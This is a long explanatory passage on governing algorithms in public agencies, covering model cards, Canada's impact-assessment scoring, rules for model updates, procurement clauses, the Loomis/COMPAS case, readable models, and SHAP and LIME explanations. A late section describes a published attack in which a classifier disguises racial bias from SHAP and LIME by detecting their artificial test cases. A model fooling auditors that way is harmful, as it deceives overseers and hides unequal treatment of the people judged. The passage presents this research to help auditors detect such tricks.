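Caputo would also require an agency that finds a weakness it cannot fix to explain why it is using the system anyway. If the vendor withholds something as a trade secret, the agency would have to record what is missing and why, so that a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified. He wants agencies to watch for drift too, a gradual loss of fit between a model and the world. For example, a model trained on disability claims made before the pandemic may do badly on long COVID claims.

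### Model cards and datasheets

Developers already have standard forms for two parts of this file. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model, sets out its intended uses and reports its performance separately for different groups and conditions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which describes why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was labelled and who maintains it. In the welfare office, a datasheet would show that investigators never checked most of the past applications, and a model card would show the poor results for shift workers.

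Both forms mostly leave out what officials do with a system's output. Suppose the caseworkers refuse 300 of the 1,000 flagged applications, though only 200 of the 1,000 contained anything wrong. At least 100 of those refusals are mistakes. A model card has no obvious place to record them, because the caseworkers made those decisions.

The omission matters even when a system recommends nothing. Veterans Affairs Canada uses a Claim Summary Tool that organises the medical and service records in disability claims and highlights key details, but employees make every decision. A model card could report how often the summaries contain false statements, but a summary that leaves out one scan could still cause a claim to be denied if nobody opens the original records. A file on the whole human-AI decision system would also cover what officials see and when, how long they have for each case, how often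 they depart from the advice, and how often the final decisions are wrong.

### Canada's assessment in numbers

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores a system's risks and sets duties based on the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules cover systems that support decisions as well as systems that make them, so a tool is still covered when a caseworker makes the final decision.

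Under the current edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, about consultation and safeguards, carry up to 77. If the welfare office were Canadian, its risk answers might add up like this:

| Risk area | Maximum | Welfare office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
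| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 94 |

The raw score is 94 out of 169, or 56%, which puts the office at Level III (high impact). Scores up to 25% fall in Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% in Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% in Level III, and anything above that in Level IV (very high).

Safeguards lower the score only if they earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, so the office needs 62 of the 77. With 62 points, it deducts 15% from its raw score of 94, leaving 79.9, or 47% of 169, which is Level II. With 61 points, it deducts nothing and stays at Level III. One answer, such as whether the office logs changes to the model, could therefore move the project down a level. A riskier system with a raw score of 105 would stay at Level III even after the deduction.

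The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review at Levels II, III and IV, so the office would need outside experts to examine its system either way. A higher level requires a more demanding type of review and more human involvement in the decisions. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

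Level I requirements are much lighter. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction. The system was rated Level I, which under the edition then in use required no peer review and imposed no special duty to notify clients.

The scoring has a worse flaw than the cutoff at 80%. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for questions about risks it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. If the welfare office could not answer questions worth 10 of its 94 points, it would score 84, just under 50%, and reach Level II without any safeguards.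 The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) reduces the problem for some questions, such as whether the training data represents the clients, by offering "unsure" as an answer and asking for the reason, so readers of the published form can at least see what the department didn't know.

The 2025 questions cover more of people's role in decisions than a model card does. Departments must say whether they log overrides, train staff about automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), and can identify which version of the system they used for each decision. They must also say whether they tested performance across groups and, if they found differences, whether those are justified. But many of the answers are yes or no, so a department can truthfully report that it has a process for logging overrides even if no caseworker has ever overridden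 the system.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, publish the final results, and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level, even if the department has carried out the measures that the level requires. The Government of Canada amended the underlying directive in June 2025 and, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, added more detailed questions to the questionnaire. An earlier Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat scale had a maximum raw score of 126, so 70 points meant Level III, but the same score is Level II on the current scale. Comparing two published assessments therefore requires checking which edition each one used.

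### When an update changes the rule

American agencies must usually announce a change to a binding rule and take public comments on it. Retraining a model can change who receives a benefit without changing the rule's text. But an agency that had to consult the public about every adjustment would rarely update its models. Caputo proposes a material-model-change trigger, under which an update calls for some process only if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned.

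He lists four kinds of effect to look for. An update may shift the approval rate or its distribution across protected groups. It may change which factors drive the output, for example from work history to medical evidence, so that claimants need to present their cases differently. It may make the system worse for one group while improving it overall. Or it may replace the model's architecture, which deserves more scrutiny than retraining the existing model.

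Suppose a disability agency uses a model that recommends granting or refusing each of 10,000 claims, and 90% of its recommendations are correct. After the supplier updates the model, accuracy is still 90%, but 300 claims get the opposite recommendation. Each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, and the total number of mistakes has not changed, so there must be 150 of each. The agency then finds that people with chronic pain account for 120 of the new mistakes but only 20 of the corrections.

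| Claimants | Number | Wrong before the update | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With chronic pain | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| All others | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 700 (8.75%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

An agency that reported only the system's accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed. The approval rate might not reveal the change either, because 150 grants could have become refusals while 150 refusals became grants. The agency has to run both versions of the system on the same stored claims and compare the results case by case. It also needs to know how often officials follow the advice, since a reversed recommendation changes someone's benefit only if the official follows it.

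Caputo would presume that enhanced process is due when outcomes move past a threshold set in advance, but he doesn't specify the threshold. Setting it in advance is essential because an agency that has already seen 3% of recommendations reversed will be tempted to set the threshold at 4%. To detect a change in reasoning, he suggests comparing the activity inside the model's neural network on a fixed set of cases before and after retraining. Almost any retraining will alter that activity, so the comparison would need a way to tell important shifts from trivial ones. Reading a sample of the 300 reversed claims is a cruder method, but staff could start the same day.

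When an update is material, the agency would revise its Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo describes this process as lighter than full notice and comment, with a burden that rises with the significance of the change. He also argues that an update that alters the operative standard in fact amends the rule, so the ordinary procedure for amendments should apply. Agencies and challengers would probably spend much time in court arguing over which updates alter the standard.

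### Would judges only be checking paperwork?

Under Caputo's third proposal, deference to audit, a judge would ask whether the agency had tested, monitored and documented its system to a set standard and obtained independent verification, rather than try to decide whether the model was right. If the agency had done this, she would presume the technical parts of its action reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but a general complaint that AI is untrustworthy would fail. An agency that had not done this work would face more sceptical review. Caputo prefers this approach to making agencies explain each output to the court, because an agency can write a good explanation afterwards for a system that works badly.

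An obvious objection is that courts would end up reviewing paperwork. Caputo admits that his mechanisms are mostly procedural, and that this is odd in an article partly about how procedure stifles government. He answers in part that an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. That addresses the burden, but the paperwork could still lack substance. A judge could find a section on performance, a figure of 90% and an auditor's signature, and uphold the system that had just become worse for 2,000 people with chronic pain.

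Whether she would do so depends on how the standard is written. If it requires agencies only to "evaluate performance", any figure will satisfy it. If it requires error rates for named groups, on test cases the agency has kept, a claimant's expert can rerun the test, leaving the judge with an ordinary dispute of fact. Caputo would make such a rerun possible by letting courts order vendors to disclose secret material confidentially to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts. The objection is strong against a vague audit standard but much weaker against a specific one, though a claimant still has to find and pay for an expert.

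The file also affects what a court can do about a failure. Cancelling every decision that a faulty system touched could leave millions of people uncertain where they stand, including many whom the fault didn't harm. Caputo would often have the court send the matter back to the agency without cancelling any decisions, unless the system had systematically denied benefits to eligible people. With a good change log, the agency could find the claims that the faulty version handled and reopen them.

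### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

Evidence from American local government suggests that vague requirements do produce paperwork that discloses little. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in. They collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers independently scored each form on a three-point scale for how much it disclosed, then settled their disagreements.

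Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure. Vendors that did give numbers usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset.

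Some vendors supplied advertising instead of results. They claimed that one system could "revolutionize government operations" and that another offered "always-available, tireless, and patient support". When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it took to write reports, which does not show whether the reports were correct.

The interviews explain a lot of this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, so vendors use them to advertise. Vendors also expect anything they send to a government to reach their competitors through public records requests. Many build on another company's language model and can't say what it was trained on because they don't know. Not all the buyers wanted more detail, and one official said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. The coalition's review mainly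 checks that the form is complete.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone. They interviewed a privacy specialist whose vendor answered more freely because it trusted the city, but they did not measure how often follow-up questions produced the missing facts. The forms were also voluntary and largely public, so vendors might disclose more in a confidential file required by law. A low score means that information was missing from the form, but the vendor may still have run the tests.

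### Putting the file into the contract

After signing a contract, a public body may find that it has no right to the information it needs for its own file. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose research Kuehnert and colleagues cite, sent open records requests to 42 American agencies and found that some governments lacked even basic facts about their systems, such as what data the models were trained on.

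*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a public buyer can turn a principle into a requirement about how people and the system interact, then write that requirement as a procurement clause. Some clauses set a minimum that every bidder must meet. Others set criteria for comparing bids, such as how clear the system's explanations are. A third kind sets out how the buyer will test the product before accepting it, preferably with the staff who will use it.

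The welfare office cannot test whether a supplier has met the requirement "The system shall be transparent." It could instead require the supplier to show caseworkers which parts of an application raised its score. Before paying, the office would give ten caseworkers sample applications containing planted errors and see whether they could find the errors. If they could not, the supplier would have to try again.

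Abbasi and colleagues group their requirements under five headings: explanation, human control, the competence and workload of users, traceability, and predictable behaviour over time. Requirements under the last heading would have caught the disability agency's update. They include notice of changes in behaviour, an approval process for new versions and guarantees of stability for critical functions. A workable clause might give the office 30 days' notice of any update, results for the old and new versions on the office's own test applications, and the right to stay on the old version until it approves the new one. Caputo's list for vendor contracts adds rights to audit the system, obtain its data and move to another supplier.

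The taxonomy is a synthesis of existing literature and still needs empirical validation. It does not show whether contracts written this way lead to better decisions, or whether small towns can get such terms from large suppliers. However, it avoids the main weakness of the FactSheet, because the buyer can refuse to accept the product if the answer is missing.

### Reading a file sceptically

Readers can often recognise bad documentation without access to the model. They can start by checking who was in the test data. Suppose the supplier tested the welfare model in a city where 5% of applicants work shifts, and it was wrong about 20% of them and 8% of everyone else. The overall error rate was 8.6% (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 8). If 30% of the welfare office's own applicants work shifts, the overall error rate there will be 11.6% (0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 8), even if the rate for each group stays the same.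 The 8.6% figure is accurate only for the test city, and if the file leaves out the error rates for each group, the office cannot calculate the rate for its own applicants.

Marketing language is harder to spot when it comes with a number than when it consists of adjectives. If nine in ten applications contain nothing wrong, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. A performance figure therefore means little unless the file also gives the test data, the measure and a comparison with a random sample of applications. It is also useful to ask what finding would have proved a statement false, because no finding could disprove a claim like "high accuracy".

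Readers can spot out-of-date documentation by checking its dates and comparing the version in the test report with the version that produced last week's scores. If the report covers version 2.2 and the office is running 2.3, the error rates are for a model that no longer decides whose application gets a closer check. An empty change log is also suspicious, especially for a language model that the supplier hosts on its own computers. If the log has no entries for two years, the supplier may have changed nothing, but it is more likely that nobody at the office asked about changes.

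## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

The system file can show how often the welfare office's model is wrong, but an applicant who scored 74 will also want to know why she got that score. To answer her, the office can either use an interpretable model or keep an opaque one and run a second program that computes a post-hoc explanation, usually a ranked list of the inputs that mattered most in her case.

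### Models that a person can follow

The simplest interpretable model is a points system. In this invented example, an application with 70 points or more goes to a caseworker for a closer check.

| Fact in the application | Points |
|---|---|
| Declared income differs from the tax record by more than 10% | 30 |
| Two or more changes of address in a year | 10 |
| Both of the above | 20 more |
| A payslip is missing | 10 |
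| An overpayment in the past three years | 20 |
| Same employer for more than two years | −10 |

The applicant who works irregular shifts has an income mismatch, two recent moves and a missing payslip, so she gets 30 + 10 + 20 + 10 = 70 points. Her adviser can do the same sum. If the tax record dates from before her hours changed and the mismatch isn't real, she should get 20 points and no closer check. The adviser can also object to the table itself, for instance because it penalises moving house, which tenants do more often than owners.

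A learning program can choose the points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its five items include one point for being 18 to 24 at release and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov, 2023) describes early warning systems in American schools that similarly add up absences, failed classes and detentions to find students who may fail.

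A points system produces few distinct totals, which makes the cutoff harder to set. If 800 applications score 80 points or more and 1,300 score 70 or more, no cutoff yields the 1,000 cases that staff can check. The office would have to draw lots among the applications with exactly 70 points or add another item to the table.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first statement that fits a case decides it. Coded legal rules, such as Avola's, look similar but don't make predictions, and a lawyer can check them against the statute line by line. A points system also needs testing on real cases, because its weights are only as reliable as the data used to set them.

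### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, is the subject of the best-known dispute over a score that nobody outside the company could follow. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed it to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. It draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. The risk part of the report shows three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. A high score means that the defendant resembles a group of people who often reoffended, but it doesn't give the defendant's own chance of reoffending.

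Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing put him at high risk on all three bars. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

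Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the score because Northpointe kept its method a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. The sentencing judge had no information that Loomis lacked. The justices upheld the sentence 7–0, although, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out, the tool's developer says he did not design it for sentencing. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

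The ruling did limit how courts may use the tool. A judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that the weights are secret, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin, that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need continued adjustment as populations change.

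The right to check the answers is useful but limited. If Loomis had found an arrest that belonged to someone else, he could have had it corrected, but without the weights nobody in the courtroom could have said whether his score should fall from nine to eight or to four. The warnings give a judge a reason to be careful, but no way to work out how much to discount the score. The sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but like the welfare caseworker, he had no way to test this.

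### Three rules that did as well

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, compares COMPAS with a model that fits in one sentence. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS learned these rules from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

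*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%, in ten rounds of testing on cases not used to build the lists. The results varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so the difference is not meaningful.

The comparison somewhat favours the rule lists. The researchers trained and tested CORELS on data from the same county, while COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample. They also counted every medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest, which ignores most of the distinctions in its ten-point scale. But a county that wanted a readable model could also train one on its own records, so a real public body would have the same advantage of local data.

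Both methods were wrong about a third of the time, and both falsely flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones. A readable model can therefore be as unequal as a secret one. But a readable model lets a defence lawyer see where the inequality may come in. For example, the number of prior offences on record depends partly on where the police patrol.

Rudin also notes that COMPAS was not produced by machine learning, and that people could probably follow it if Northpointe published it. COMPAS is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complicated models.

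### Rudin's argument

Rudin wants public bodies to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one does as well. She objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model's output in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an official relying on it doesn't know which cases those are.

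Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons. ProPublica, the news organisation that reported racial bias in COMPAS, fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores and found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. If its formula treats age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model did, race could appear to matter in that model only because it is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. Even if COMPAS does not use race, its errors may still fall unequally on Black defendants, as the comparison with the rule lists suggests.

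Her second argument is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

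Officials also have to combine a score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes the crime's seriousness may give it too little weight.

Finally, longer questionnaires give staff more chances to make typing errors. Rudin says that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 5% for a model with five entries. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) lists people who had significant criminal histories but low COMPAS scores for violence. An outsider cannot tell whether the formula or a typing error produced those scores.

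### Where the argument is weaker

A points table doesn't work for a medical scan or a doctor's letter, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has brought major gains on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models. These gains are the best reason to use an opaque model, but they don't make the explanations any better. A common method for images highlights the areas that affected the output. In Rudin's example, the areas highlighted to explain why a photograph might show a Siberian husky look almost the same as those highlighted to explain why it might show a transverse flute.

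A public body can often confine the opaque model to part of the task. A language model could read a doctor's letter and record that the claimant cannot walk 200 metres, an official could check that fact against the letter, and coded rules could handle the rest of the claim. The official still would not know how the model read the letter, but could check the result without relying on an explanation of how the model reached it.

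The claim about tables is also less certain than it was in 2018. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), recent neural networks match or beat boosted decision trees, long the most accurate method, on tables with up to 100,000 rows. Some of these networks were trained on many other tables and need no further training on a new one. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) finds that a leading example, TabPFN v2, can be interpreted only with post-hoc tools. But boosted trees are opaque too, so comparisons with them don't show how much accuracy a public body would lose by choosing a points system.

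Direct comparisons give mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models on seven datasets using a measure on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for boosted trees. On another it scored only 0.358 against 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. An office that tried only the weighted sum would have wrongly concluded that it needed an opaque model.

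*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to predict which method would do best on it. The methods that did the most to keep the model small also took much longer to train. This is a drawback, but a minor one for an office that trains a model once a year and uses it on 10,000 people.

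A model that its supplier calls a "glass box" may still be too hard for a caseworker to follow. An additive model, for example, gives each input, or each pair of inputs, its own chart and adds up the results. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the charts for pairs are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. His simpler version was nearly as accurate as the irregular ones on six datasets.

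Officials also worry that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed model rewards real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by paying debts. That argument is weaker for the welfare office, where an applicant could lower her score by 30 points by not reporting that she had moved. But the office could let caseworkers, auditors and courts read the whole table and withhold only the weights from the public.

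### Dividing a score into shares

If the office keeps its opaque model, it can explain single scores with SHAP, a popular tool that uses the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the inputs are the participants and the score is what they produce together.

A model might score an application 80 when it has both an income mismatch and an address change, and 30 when it has neither. The mismatch alone adds 20 points, the address change alone adds 10, and both together add 50. The combination therefore adds 20 points beyond the separate effects, and there is no obvious way to divide those points between the two inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average number of points it contributes when the inputs are added one at a time, across every possible order.

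| Order | Income mismatch adds | Address change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch first | 20 (from 30 to 50) | 30 (from 50 to 80) |
| Address change first | 40 (from 40 to 80) | 10 (from 30 to 40) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is what i then adds to the score. With two inputs, the first bracket is always ½. The mismatch gets ½ × (50 − 30) +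 ½ × (80 − 40) = 30, and the address change gets ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 20.

The shares add up to the 50 points that separate this application from the baseline of 30. An official can see from them that the mismatch weighed more than the move, and where in the file to look first. But she can't predict the effect of a correction by subtracting a share from the score. If the address change turns out to be a clerical error, the score falls by 30, from 80 to 50, because the effect of the combination disappears as well. An official who subtracted the move's share of 20 would expect a score of 60. If the office lowered its cutoff to 55, she would wrongly conclude that the application still needed a closer check. To find the effect of a correction, she should correct the data and run the model again.

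The shares also depend on the baseline. If the office compared this applicant only with people who had recently moved, the baseline would be 40. The mismatch would get all 40 of the remaining points and the address change none, even though the application and the model would be the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore ask anyone who reports such shares to state the assumptions behind them, including the baseline.

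Another assumption concerns what it means for an input to be absent. A model needs a value for every input, so the software fills the gaps with other applicants' values. It can draw these from all other applicants, or only from those whose known facts resemble the applicant's. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, and income and employment, for instance, are not.

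None of this shows that moving house causes wrong payments. SHAP describes only the model's arithmetic, and the caseworker's reasons lie outside it.

### A simple copy of the model near one case

LIME, another popular tool, makes many altered copies of an application and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more influence to copies that closely resemble the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. Researchers call the sum a local surrogate model because it approximates the real model only for applications similar to the original.

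LIME and SHAP can give different numbers for the same score without either being wrong. In the example, suppose LIME gives almost no weight to copies that lack both facts, because they are least like the original. Its best-fitting sum then gives about 40 points to the mismatch and 30 to the address change, whereas the Shapley values were 30 and 20. LIME has estimated the effect of removing one fact at a time, while SHAP has divided the facts' combined effect between them. An official who saw only the numbers would not know which of these they measured.

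### Several explanations for one decision

With two inputs, both tools at least rank the mismatch first, but with more inputs their rankings often differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders.

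For images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two methods that work on single pixels had a correlation of almost zero. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of responses, practitioners either described a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

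Newer tools have not removed the problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on a model of credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. An official deciding which documents to look at might be able to use either list, but one stating "the main reason" in a refusal letter would have to choose between them.

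Explanations can also differ when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to compare models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the rankings of inputs differed substantially, and most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and weighted sums. SHAP may be describing each model accurately, because two models can reach the same answer by different arithmetic. But the reason an applicant receives can then depend on which product the office bought, even if every product would have flagged her.

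An applicant may even get a different explanation from the same product on a different day. SHAP can't calculate the exact shares for most models with many inputs. With sixty inputs, it would have to consider 2⁵⁹ groups (more than 500 quadrillion) for each input, so it works from samples. Faster versions exist for some kinds of model, including decision trees. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases, each time with a new sample of 100 people to fill in the absent inputs. For a neural network on one large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important input 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%.

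The results were more stable on two smaller datasets, where the leading input kept its place in 96 to 97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues also tried summarizing the background data. This made the results much more stable, but the top three inputs often differed from those SHAP found with the full data. An office can't solve the problem by fixing the random sample, because the program may then give the same wrong answer every time. The researchers recommend reporting the results of several runs.

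The way an office prepares its data can also affect explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bands without changing the classifier. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP shares changed a lot although the predicted class stayed the same. But the rankings hardly changed, and the top three inputs were the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from run to run. On this evidence, an office that uses SHAP would do better to tell people which inputs mattered most than to give them exact point values.

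### Models built to look innocent

The failures described so far are accidental, but a supplier can also produce a false explanation on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model that classified defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone, then hid this from both explanation tools.

The trick exploits the altered copies that LIME and SHAP make of a person's data. These copies change some facts and leave others, which often produces combinations that no real person has. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases. Their model based its decisions on race for real defendants and on an irrelevant input, which the researchers had added, for artificial ones. The tools learned mostly from artificial cases, so they reported that the irrelevant input mattered.

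LIME ranked the irrelevant input as the most important one for every defendant in the test, while the model's decisions about real defendants remained exactly as racist as before. The attack worked less well against SHAP. It moved race out of first place in 84% of cases, and the disguised model matched the original's decisions for 91% of real defendants. With two irrelevant inputs, the attack worked in only 67% of cases.

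*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect such bias much better than either alone. Using these combinations makes cheating harder but does not prevent it. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a developer can still disguise an unfair model when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

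These experiments show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they are not evidence that any public body has bought such a model. Counting the decisions about real defendants by race is a fairly simple defence. It would have exposed Slack's model at once, because that model flagged every Black defendant and nobody else. Explanations can help an auditor decide where to look, but they should never count as proof that a model treats people equally.

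### How to make the choice

Rudin suggests two rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would make any organisation that introduces an opaque model report how accurate readable models are at the same task. The milder rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide in advance what counts as equal performance. It also forces the supplier to try building a readable model, and an office can follow it without waiting for a law.

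1. Decide what "better" means before seeing any results. The welfare office might count the wrong payments that each model finds in 1,000 closer checks, overall and among shift workers. It might also decide that an opaque model has to find at least 20 more to be worth having.

2. Train several readable models and the opaque one on the same past applications. Include at least a points system, a decision tree and an additive model, since no readable method wins consistently. Then have every model pick its top 1,000 from the same new batch of 10,000.

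3. Check the applications on which the models disagree. Suppose the opaque model and the best readable one share 700 of their 1,000 picks. Those 700 count equally for both, so caseworkers need to check only the 300 that each model picked alone, without knowing which model picked them. If they find 45 wrong payments in the opaque model's 300 and 35 in the readable model's, the gap is 10. That is below the office's threshold, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

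4. If the readable model falls short, read the cases it missed. They may reveal a combination of facts that the office can add as one more line in the points table, as with the income mismatch and the address change.

5. Give the readable model to caseworkers who did not build it. If they cannot work out the score for ten sample applications, or fail to notice a planted error, the model is too complicated and the office should simplify it and compare again.

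6. If the opaque model still wins by more than the threshold, or if the task involves text or images, record the size of the gain and publish the best readable result beside it. Limit the opaque model to the part of the task that needs it.

7. Record which explanation method the office uses, with which baseline and which version of the model. Run it at least five times for each case and show the official only the inputs that stay near the top. When someone disputes a fact, correct it, run the model again and report the new score.

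The third step takes the most staff time, since 600 extra checks are more than half the number the caseworkers normally do in a year. An office that cannot spare the time can check a random 100 from each group of 300, but it can then detect only a large difference. If it finds no difference, it has no evidence that the opaque model is better, and it should use the points table.

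## Giving the affected person reasons

A points table or a ranked list of inputs can explain a score, but an applicant who is refused a benefit needs an explanation of the decision. She gets a refusal letter and a month to appeal. The letter has to tell her that a computer played a part and give her enough information to check the facts the office relied on, understand why the caseworker refused, and appeal in time.

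### Two letters for the same refusal

Suppose the caseworker refused because one payslip was missing. The office could send this:

> After a thorough assessment supported by modern technology, we cannot approve your application because you did not sufficiently document your circumstances. We reached this decision in line with the applicable rules. You may have a right of appeal.

All of this may be true, but the applicant can do almost nothing with it. She doesn't know which document to send or when her time runs out, and "modern technology" could mean a spreadsheet. A useful letter is longer:

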